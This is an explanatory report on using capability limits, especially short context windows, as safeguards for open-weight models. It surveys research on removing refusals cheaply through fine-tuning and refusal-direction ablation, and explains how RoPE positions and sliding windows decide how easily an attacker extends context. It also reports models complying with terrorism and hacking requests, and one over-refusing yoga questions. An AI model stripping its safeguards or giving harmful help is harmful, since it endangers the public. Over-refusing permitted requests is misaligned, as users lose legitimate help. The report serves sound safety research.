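# Context window limits and other capability limits as safety controls for open-weight models

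## Open-weight models, safety training and the case for limiting capability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight families. A closed model such as Anthropic's Claude stays on servers that its developer or a business partner controls, and users send it text over the internet.

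Developers usually train their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but people who download the models can remove the refusals with further training. One possible answer is to limit what the released model can do. A short context window, which restricts how much text the model can take into account at once, would be one such limit. The hope is that a model without its refusals would still be poor at long, complicated harmful work, and that lengthening its window would take an attacker far more resources than removing the refusals did.

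### How refusals get into a model, and out again

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The model gains most of its core knowledge at this stage (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

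Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune a model to remove its safety training. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* describes an experiment that used one rented graphics processor and less than $200 to remove the refusals from what was then Meta's largest open chat model. By late 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models tuned specifically to lack safeguards, according to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025).

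The Llama 2 researchers concluded from their result that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." A developer that limits a model's capability is trying to avoid that choice. It gives up on controlling behaviour after release but distributes the model anyway, relying on the model being unable to do the worst things well.

### What the developer loses at download

With a closed model, refusals are only one layer of protection. A content filter, a separate program that is often a smaller model, checks both the user's text and the model's answer. The developer also keeps logs, looks for suspicious patterns and closes accounts. These measures work because every request passes through machines the developer runs.

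Users who run a model on their own machines can choose whether to use a filter. Casper and colleagues think it is worth shipping filters alongside the weights, but call them trivial to disable. Filters also leave the model itself unchanged. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that Llama Guard and WildGuard, two published filter models, remain useful in a deployed service but cannot stop anyone from changing the weights. Developers also cannot monitor how a downloaded copy is used, because it sends them no logs.

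Once a model's weights are released, the ability to recall it is the hardest safeguard to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing gpt-oss-120b, every existing copy would still work. In a July 2026 statement opposing a ban on open-weight models, Anthropic likewise said they could be riskier than closed models because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them.

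Safety testing is also limited because a developer evaluates the original model before release, but people may then use a version that someone has fine-tuned, merged with another model or connected to tools. A good safety result for the original doesn't carry over to these versions. Any safeguard meant to survive release has to be in the weights and keep working when other people edit them.

### Willingness and ability

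Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves in place the knowledge and skill needed to answer them, so a little fine-tuning can bring the harmful answers back. With a capability limit, the released model lacks something the harmful task requires, and an attacker has to supply it.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applies this reasoning to the company's own Inkling models. The company did not count refusals as a durable safeguard. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber capability. The variants offered no new help beyond what existing open models already gave, and the company judged release unlikely to add material risk. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it judges risk relative to models already available. But the company was right to test what an open-weight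 model can do once it no longer refuses requests.

Developers can reduce a model's capability by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, by trying to make a trained model forget a subject (unlearning), or by releasing a smaller model. The evidence so far suggests that the choice matters a great deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which filtering biohazard text from the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to acquiring that knowledge through fine-tuning as methods applied after pretraining did. It also reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning, which is designed to survive retraining, holds for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. However, Casper and colleagues note that one team applied a form of data filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

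A missing ability can be hard or easy to restore. The filtering result is encouraging for capability limits in general, but it concerns knowledge of a subject. A context limit withholds the ability to work over a long input, and we can't infer how hard that is to restore from how hard it is to restore filtered knowledge.

### The context window

The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It holds much more than the user's question. *Context Windows*, a help page from the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists what counts against it: the operator's standing instructions, every earlier message in the conversation, uploaded documents, web search results and the model's reply. The software sends the whole conversation again with each new message, so a long exchange uses up the window quickly.

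An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools over many steps, and the context window is its working memory. The files it opens, the error messages it gets back and the long chains of reasoning that current models write before they answer all take up room in the window. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* ties long context to these uses and also to training, because when a model learns from its attempts at long tasks, each attempt is itself a long text. Longer contexts require more hardware memory, since the memory a model needs for earlier tokens grows in proportion to their number, as Raschka explains in *Why context length matters*.

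A developer who wants a model to be less useful for sustained autonomous work, but still able to answer questions and draft letters, might reasonably consider limiting its context window first.

### The argument in four premises

No safeguard in the weights is absolute. Casper and colleagues put it flatly: with enough fine-tuning on enough data, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make doing so onerous enough. The case for a context limit is therefore an argument about costs, and it needs all four of these claims:

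1. Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap.
2. A short context window seriously hinders the kinds of misuse that matter most.
3. Lengthening the window costs an attacker far more than removing the refusals.
4. That cost stays high for as long as the model is worth misusing.

Few people dispute that refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models. If they were hard to remove, developers could rely on them and would have little reason to limit a model's capabilities.

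The claim about misuse is harder to assess because "misuse" covers such different activities. A dangerous question and its answer may fit in a few hundred tokens, so a short context window would not block them. A limit seems far more likely to hinder an intrusion into a company's network, in which the model must keep track of dozens of machines and hundreds of commands. But an attacker could try to get around the limit with scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Scaffolding can store notes outside the window and feed back only what the next step requires, though how much ability this recovers has to be tested.

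The proposal's only distinctive feature is the cost asymmetry, the gap between the two costs, and its size depends on what the developer has limited. If the limit is a setting in a file that comes with the weights, an attacker can simply edit it, though the model may then perform badly on long inputs. If the limit reflects the lengths of text on which the model trained, the attacker may also have to do some training. Another weakness of the proposal is that attackers can use ordinary engineering work on context extension, which is common because nearly everyone who builds language models wants longer windows. Few people publish methods for putting dangerous biology knowledge back into a model.

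How long a limit keeps a capability hard to get depends as much on the attacker's alternatives as on the model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, and *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay of August 2026, puts the gap at about six months. Once an equally capable unrestricted model is available, attackers can use it instead of unlocking the restricted one, so the limit no longer protects anyone.

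### Who has proposed it

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. It is easy to find its parts, and to find people who come close.

The most explicit statement about limiting context as a safety measure comes from Anthropic, which decided against it. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a way of getting past refusals that depends on very long inputs. The company wrote that the "simplest way to entirely prevent" it would be to limit the context window, but it preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. The post was not about open-weight models. A shorter window would have protected the model's refusals, whereas in the open-weight proposal the refusals are already gone and the window has to provide the protection by itself.

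In September 2026, Toh and Jain proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access to AI systems should narrow as their capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. The model has three tiers. "AI for Learning" is for students and the general public, with open weights and anonymous use. "AI for Exploration" is for researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that tighten as systems get stronger. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is never available for download, and vetted organisations use it through interfaces that log their use and that the operator can shut off. Toh and Jain want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers.

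Models in the learning tier are to have their capability "bounded by design rather than by a policy applied afterwards". A context limit follows the same general principle, but the means Toh and Jain give for this tier are a small model or a distilled one, which is trained to imitate a larger model.

A context limit would affect how the scheme grades a system's autonomy. The scheme assigns tiers along four axes (capability, autonomy, the stakes of the domain, and a combination of declared use and demonstrated safety), and a system goes in the highest tier that any axis indicates. The autonomy axis runs from 0, for a system that only answers direct prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the frontier tier even if its raw capability wouldn't. A developer could argue that a model with a tiny window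 cannot operate for extended periods and so belongs in a lower tier. But Toh and Jain regard the power to monitor or revoke as largely unnecessary in the learning tier because they think its models can do little harm. If a model were placed there because of its short window and somebody lengthened the window, the model would be in the wrong tier and nobody could recall it. Toh and Jain propose checking whether a system's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, and a context limit would have to pass an equivalent test before it could justify open release.

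Technical researchers have mostly focused on safeguards other than context limits. Casper and colleagues sort the safeguards specific to open weights into five categories: curating training data, tamper-resistant training and unlearning, testing models under tampering, staged release, and tracing models after release. They based the list partly on four earlier overviews, one of them by the UK AI Security Institute. Limits on context length are not among the five. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) lists capability removal among existing approaches, but uses the term to mean unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper about what training-time defences cannot achieve, names "architectural interventions" as a promising direction. These might include a context limit, depending on how the developer builds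 it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay about open models, finds no workable proposals for defending against catastrophic risks from them.

There appears to be no direct experiment either. Researchers could take a capable model with a short context window, remove its refusals, and measure how well it performs on long harmful tasks or safe stand-ins for them. They could then give a team a fixed budget to lengthen the window or work around it, and measure again. Without that result, the evidence has to come from studies done for other reasons, many by engineers trying to make windows longer.

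### How far practice is from the proposal

According to Anthropic, a typical context window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 words. UCSB lists the windows available through its service as 128,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b and 256,000 tokens (around 190,000 words) each for Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The developers' stated maximums may be higher, since a host can set a lower limit. Neither Gemma 4 26B nor Qwen3.8-27B is among the largest models, so long context is no longer limited to those. Closed models offer even longer windows. In March 2026, Anthropic made windows of a million tokens generally available for two of its models, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

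A developer who returned to a 4,000-token context window for safety would offer one sixty-fourth of what Gemma and Qwen users already have. This would hurt everyone who wants a model to read a contract or a codebase, and most of those people have no harmful purpose.

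## How safety training is removed, and at what cost

The case for a context limit starts from the claim that refusals are cheap to remove. Researchers have tested this claim since 2023, and one reported removing a large model's refusals for less than $2.50 in computing time. Most also checked how well the model worked afterwards. If retraining ruined a model along with its refusals, attackers would gain little and developers would have less need for a second safeguard.

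### Why a small change is enough

Safety fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it any chemistry or hacking, only make it less likely to refuse. Whether it refuses seems to depend heavily on the first few words of its reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of output. The researchers made refusal openings more likely in a model with no safety training, and it became about as safe as a safety-trained one. But the protection quickly fails if anything makes the reply start differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence built around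 those first tokens, still treats shallow safety training as normal in current models.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers each layer computes as a model processes text, and they can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In each model, the team found one direction in that space that controlled refusal. When they erased it, refusals dropped sharply on a test set of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

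Anyone with the weights can make the erasure permanent by editing them, without any training or examples of harmful answers. On 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, the edited Qwen 72B complied 78% of the time, against 8.5% for the original. The edited Llama 2 70B complied only 4.4% of the time with Meta's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but 62.9% without it. People who run a downloaded model choose their own system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open weights.

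The single-direction account of refusal now looks like a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, and that parts of the refusal behaviour survive when researchers erase a direction. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, which suggests a shared core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separated recognising harm from refusing. A model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it, so an attacker only needs to break the link between recognition and refusal, and can leave the recognition intact.

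### What removal has cost

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) is still a common reference point for cost. The experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This let the researchers retrain the 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. They tested it on 783 harmful questions in seven categories, including hacking, weapons and misinformation. The refusal rate fell from 78.9% to 0.4% in the first version of the paper, and from 95% to 0.6% in the May 2024 revision.

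The revision also added 103 questions about copyright, a subject the fine-tuning data had not covered. The modified model refused 1.9% of the whole set, which works out at roughly a dozen of the copyright questions. The loss of refusals had spread well beyond the subjects the training targeted. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on a test of common-sense reasoning changed by the same amount. These differences are too small to show either improvement or damage.

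In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This cost under $0.20, and the model then answered nearly any harmful request. They got similar results with the smallest Llama 2-Chat model. The researchers used a hundred or fewer examples to largely undo safety training that takes thousands or even millions.

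Ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them also worked. Ordinary datasets used to make models more helpful had the same effect to a lesser degree. A company that adapts an open model for tutoring school pupils could therefore weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses this research to argue that restricting open weights is misdirected, because most commercial models offer fine-tuning too. The argument is fair on price, since the $0.20 removal of safety training was done on a closed model. But Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing so that it could improve its fine-tuning service, whereas a developer cannot fix a copy that has already been downloaded.

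The cost of removing safety training from open models kept falling. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one processor, for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took half an hour on a free Google service. Volkov reports that removal took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

The drop from $200 to $2.50 somewhat overstates the trend, because the earlier budget included the cost of generating training data, whereas Volkov reused data from previous projects. None of these sums covers the researchers' time.

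Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safety training, because the result can be shared. Volkov's training produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3. An attacker who can't fine-tune a model can download the file, or a complete model that somebody has already modified.

### What the model can still do

A multiple-choice exam is a narrow test of whether removing safety training damaged a model's capabilities. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used a wider set of measures in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which covers two model families, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. On all but the largest, they also tried Arditi and colleagues' method of erasing the refusal direction.

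Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology questions. Removing refusals raised compliance to as much as 95%. It barely changed accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

To put the two together, the team multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

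For most of the original Llama models, the product of compliance rate and accuracy stayed below 0.05 regardless of model size. After the refusals were removed, the product grew with model size. At 95% compliance, 55% accuracy gives a product of 0.52, and 85% accuracy gives 0.81. The difference before and after removal, called the safety gap, was widest for the largest models.

The formula is crude. The knowledge test has four options per question, so a model that guessed at random and complied 95% of the time would still score 0.24. The questions are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overestimates the danger if models do worse on the real ones. The results also cover only two model families. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if refusals hide an ability without reducing it. The more a model can do, the more an attacker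 gains by removing its refusals, and a limit on the ability itself would at least cap that gain.

Removing safety training by fine-tuning had a side effect that the multiple-choice scores missed. The team's fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though larger models lost less. The stable MMLU score in the Llama 2 experiment may therefore hide some damage, but attackers can avoid most such damage by erasing the refusal direction, which caused no such loss.

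### What a large budget adds

All of these researchers imitated an attacker with little money. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated one who has technical skill and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They did this work before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025.

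OpenAI easily removed the model's refusals with an extra round of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Refusals of unsafe requests fell close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The extra training substantially improved performance in biology, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it got better at the subject and at searching the web. The modified gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3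 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an earlier open model.

The team trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges and gave it a terminal and a web browser, but its performance on professional-level problems improved only slightly, within the margin of error. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked security knowledge.

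This is some evidence for the cost asymmetry. A modest amount of extra training stopped gpt-oss from refusing harmful requests, but OpenAI's best methods could not make it much better at hacking. It lacked judgement and persistence over a long task even though it already had a context window of 128,000 tokens, so a long window doesn't supply those abilities by itself. The result doesn't show how hard it is to give a capable model a longer window.

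OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the risk, including small training sets and basic scaffolding. There is no agreed standard for judging such tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering.

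### Open models in 2026

Some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 had no refusals for attackers to remove, at least for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, evaluated Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before the planned release of its weights, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

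The clearest recent figures for models with refusals in place come from a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026, reports the results. The pilot sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, and 57% of all responses were full refusals. Two of the models were versions with their safety training deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

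There is less evidence about the largest models. According to the same article, someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but it is not publicly known whether the newest models of that class resist such removal. Removing refusals at that scale can also degrade performance. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for a home computer, so an attacker would need to rent powerful hardware or find a host willing to run a modified copy. This raises the cost of using such a model for legitimate users as well as criminals.

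### What refusals were for

Developers can fairly object that they never meant refusals to withstand modification, and Qi and colleagues agree that the common training methods restrict a model's behaviour in use and were not designed to cover later fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues observed that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its safety training in detail but did not discuss people who might fine-tune it away. Refusals are still useful because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. Someone who asks for something reckless on a whim will probably often give up when the model refuses.

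Although safety training can be removed from open-weight models, some developers have used the unmodified model's refusal rate to estimate how much harm a release could do. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed disclosures by Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no indication that any of the three had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

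The Llama and Qwen models in the safety-gap study had only standard safety training. Training that resists tampering might narrow the gap in future models, although attempts so far have proved brittle.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model can stop refusing without becoming helpful. The usual measure records whether the model tried to answer, so Volkov warns that a model could score highly while writing gibberish. Lermen and colleagues mostly detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and had a person check one of the tests. Arditi and colleagues added a second model to judge whether the answers contained harmful material.

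Phrase searches can also make a model look safer than it is. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 15% of responses warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content. A search for apologetic wording could easily count those as refusals.

Harm depends on uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure this by running equivalent web searches and grading the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. This method measures uplift more directly than a refusal rate does, but it grades text rather than what a person manages to do with it. Also, 25 of the 27 models still had their safety training, so the results give little evidence of how much uplift removing that training adds. Lermen and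 colleagues themselves described the misuse risk from the models of their day as limited.

None of this makes refusals harder to remove, but an attacker who removes them may still have a model that isn't much use. For example, the original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks, but it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Kimi K3 didn't refuse either. In the UK AISI and CAISI evaluation, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and it finished the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and OpenAI's networks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But refusals can't explain why Kimi K3 got so much further.

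## Where a context limit sits in a transformer

A developer can give an open-weight model a short context window in three ways. It can set a low limit in the configuration file that comes with the weights or in the settings of the server that runs the model. It can train the model only on short texts. Or it can choose an architecture that cannot access or retain distant tokens. A release announcement could describe any of these as a 4,096-token window, but an attacker could remove a configured limit in seconds, while removing an architectural one might require retraining much of the model.

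### A number in a file

A model's configuration file contains the settings that software uses to run the weights, including the number of layers, their sizes and, usually, the maximum input length. Software that enforces this maximum rejects or shortens longer inputs, but the setting doesn't change the weights. If a company trains a model on texts of 128,000 tokens and publishes it with a limit of 4,096, anyone can raise the limit back to 128,000 just by editing the file. The same setting on the company's own server does restrict that server's users, because they can't edit it.

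More often, the limit is just the length of text the model was trained on. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and set their limit to match, as Chen, Wong and colleagues explain in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (2023). Raising the limit lets such a model accept longer text, but the model may be unable to use it. In *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey prepared with AI assistance, Li (2026) stresses that being able to calculate a position far beyond the trained length doesn't mean the model can understand text there. This is because of how a transformer tracks each token's position.

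### Attention and rotary positions

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work side by side in each layer, and each head goes through the same steps:

1. It multiplies the numbers that represent each token by trained weights, which produces three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. A common length for each list, written d, is 128.
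2. For the token it is processing, it compares the query with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the square root of d. The outcome is a score for each earlier token.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using a function called softmax. Softmax is exponential, so a token with a much higher score than the others takes nearly all the weight.
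4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the total on.

These scores don't depend on a token's position. Li shows that shuffling the input to plain attention only shuffles the output in the same way. Developers therefore have to supply the order separately. *Jet-Long* (2026) reports that most modern open-weight models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) for this.

RoPE splits the 128 numbers of each query and key into 64 pairs. It treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface and rotates the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. For the token at position m and the pair numbered j, counting from 0 to 63, the angle in radians is:

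angle = m × base^(−2j/d)

The base is a constant that the developer picks, commonly 10,000. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, call the number of tokens a pair needs for one full turn its wavelength:

wavelength = 2π × base^(2j/d)

Li compares the pairs to clocks that run at different speeds. Pair 0 completes a turn about every six tokens, so it clearly distinguishes neighbouring tokens, but its readings repeat. The slow pairs barely move from one token to the next, but they can tell a token 500 places back from one 3,000 places back.

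The query and the key both rotate, and only the difference between their angles affects the score. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, pair j contributes

A cos((m − n)θ) + B sin((m − n)θ)

where θ is base^(−2j/d), and A and B depend on the content of the two tokens. A head that has learned to attend to the previous word can therefore do so anywhere in a text.

### Past the trained length

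Llama 2, for example, has a base of 10,000, a d of 128 and a trained length of 4,096 tokens. Its slowest pair, number 63, has a wavelength of 2π × 10,000^(126/128), or about 54,000 tokens. Over 4,096 tokens, that pair's arrow covers 7.5% of a turn, or 27 degrees, so the model's weights were trained only on that narrow range of angles. Over an input of 32,768 tokens, the arrow turns 217 degrees, and most of those angles are new to the model.

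*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 18 of Llama 2's 64 pairs have this problem. These pairs make up the last 36 of the 128 dimensions and never complete a turn during training, while the first 92 dimensions complete at least one. After fine-tuning with larger bases, the scores on long texts from the first 92 dimensions stayed fairly steady at every distance, but those from the last 36 varied widely.

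*Beyond Real* (2025) describes how some cosines turn negative for the first time when the input is longer than in training. A cosine turns negative after a quarter turn, and by the wavelength formula, nine of Llama 2's 64 pairs don't rotate that far in 4,096 tokens. In training, those nine pairs always multiplied A by a positive number. When that number turns negative on a longer input, a match that used to raise a token's score lowers it.

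Chen and colleagues at Meta add that attention scores can become very large. They fitted a curve of the RoPE form to random points at distances from 0 to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but went beyond 8,000 outside it. Nearly every curve they fitted had the same problem. Training keeps the sum of 64 waves in a normal range only at the distances it covers.

Output degrades severely past the trained length. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is effectively choosing between at each step. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.2 at its trained length of 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, which is comparable to an untrained model. Chen and colleagues report that a LLaMA model asked a question at position 3,000 can't answer it even when the evidence is only 100 tokens back, at position 2,900. The likely explanation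 is softmax. If a token at an unfamiliar distance gets an extremely high score, it takes weight away from every other token, including the relevant ones nearby.

The breakdown starts somewhat past the limit. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) tested a small RoPE model on gradually longer inputs. Perplexity was 19.3 at 1,024 tokens, 19.4 at 1,224 and 25.7 at 1,724. A model using ALiBi, which replaces the rotations with a penalty that grows with distance, improved slightly over the same range. A developer who wants the trained length to act as a limit would therefore have to choose a position scheme that breaks down beyond it.

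Unfamiliar angles are one cause among several. *Jet-Long* notes that softmax divides its weight among more tokens as the input grows, so irrelevant tokens receive more of it in total. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that even models trained without any position scheme fail beyond their window, because they form an internal representation of position that breaks down at new lengths. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) argues that as contexts grow, an attention head faces a trade-off between telling neighbouring tokens apart and keeping its preferences for content stable. Under the paper's assumptions, a head can't do both beyond a certain length. The proof covers a single head in a single layer, so it doesn't establish a limit for a whole model.

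### How developers set the trained length

Training on long texts takes a lot of computation because attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. Developers therefore do most of the training on short texts and lengthen them near the end. Meta extended Llama 3's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of text, as quoted in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024). *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports extending the context of a small open model for mathematics and web search from 16,000 tokens to 64,000 and then 256,000.

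This makes it easy to release a model with a short trained length. A developer could publish the model from before the lengthening stages, and skipping those stages would save money. An attacker who wanted a longer context would then have to do the lengthening.

An attacker would need fewer than 800 billion tokens, because Meta was aiming for the best model it could make. Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA's context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens in 1,000 training steps by rescaling the position numbers first. Without rescaling, more than 10,000 steps of training on longer texts raised the length it could use to only 2,560 tokens. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens with less than 0.1% as much data as its original training. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed RoPE from trained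 models. After a short retraining on texts of the original length, the models could retrieve facts from inputs twice that long.

### Architectures with no long reach

Some designs limit the context more directly. The oldest, used in Google's 2018 model BERT, stores one trained vector for each position in a table and adds it to the token at that position. If the table has 512 rows, the model cannot process token 513 because there is no vector to add to it. An attacker can raise this limit by adding rows to the table and training them, since the rest of the network has no fixed length.

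Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent ones. Information can still travel further, because a token that takes in information from earlier tokens in one layer can pass it to later tokens in the next. If every layer of a 32-layer model had a 128-token window, this relay could span about 4,096 tokens, though it may carry little in practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that rebuilding the sliding-window state from one window of text, without the full relay, caused negligible loss. But that model also has attention that reaches distant text directly, so it depends less on the relay than a pure sliding-window model would.

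The width of a sliding window is a setting that determines which attention scores the software computes. It isn't stored in the weights, and the queries and keys have the same size whatever the width. An attacker can therefore widen the window by changing a number, but the model won't have trained on the longer distances between tokens. This is the same limit as a trained context length, and it probably has the same kinds of remedy.

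A developer can't simply add a sliding window after training either. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) restricted Llama 2, which Meta had trained with full attention, to the latest 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity rose to 5,158. The model had learned to put much of its attention on the first few tokens of any text, whatever they were, and keeping those tokens available restored its performance.

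Recurrent layers are a more fundamental change. A recurrent layer folds each new token into a fixed-size summary of everything so far, instead of keeping a key and a value for every token. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes one widely used type, Gated DeltaNet, whose summary is a d × d matrix. If d is 128, the matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens take up in one attention head. The summary may cover a million tokens, so it has to drop details. An attacker can't enlarge it by editing a setting, because the shape of the weights determines its size. To let the model look up an exact line from 100,000 tokens ago, the attacker would have to add attention layers and train them.

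Current models use these designs to save memory, and they keep some full attention to preserve long-range recall. In ZGCM-1, 27 layers have a 128-token window and five attend to the whole context, which is enough for a 256,000-token context. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has one full-attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). To limit context through the architecture, a developer would have to leave out the full-attention layers.

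### The memory a long context needs

An attacker who lifts a limit still has to run the model on long inputs, and this takes memory. For each new token the model writes, every attention head needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. They don't change, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. This store is the KV cache, and its size for each token is:

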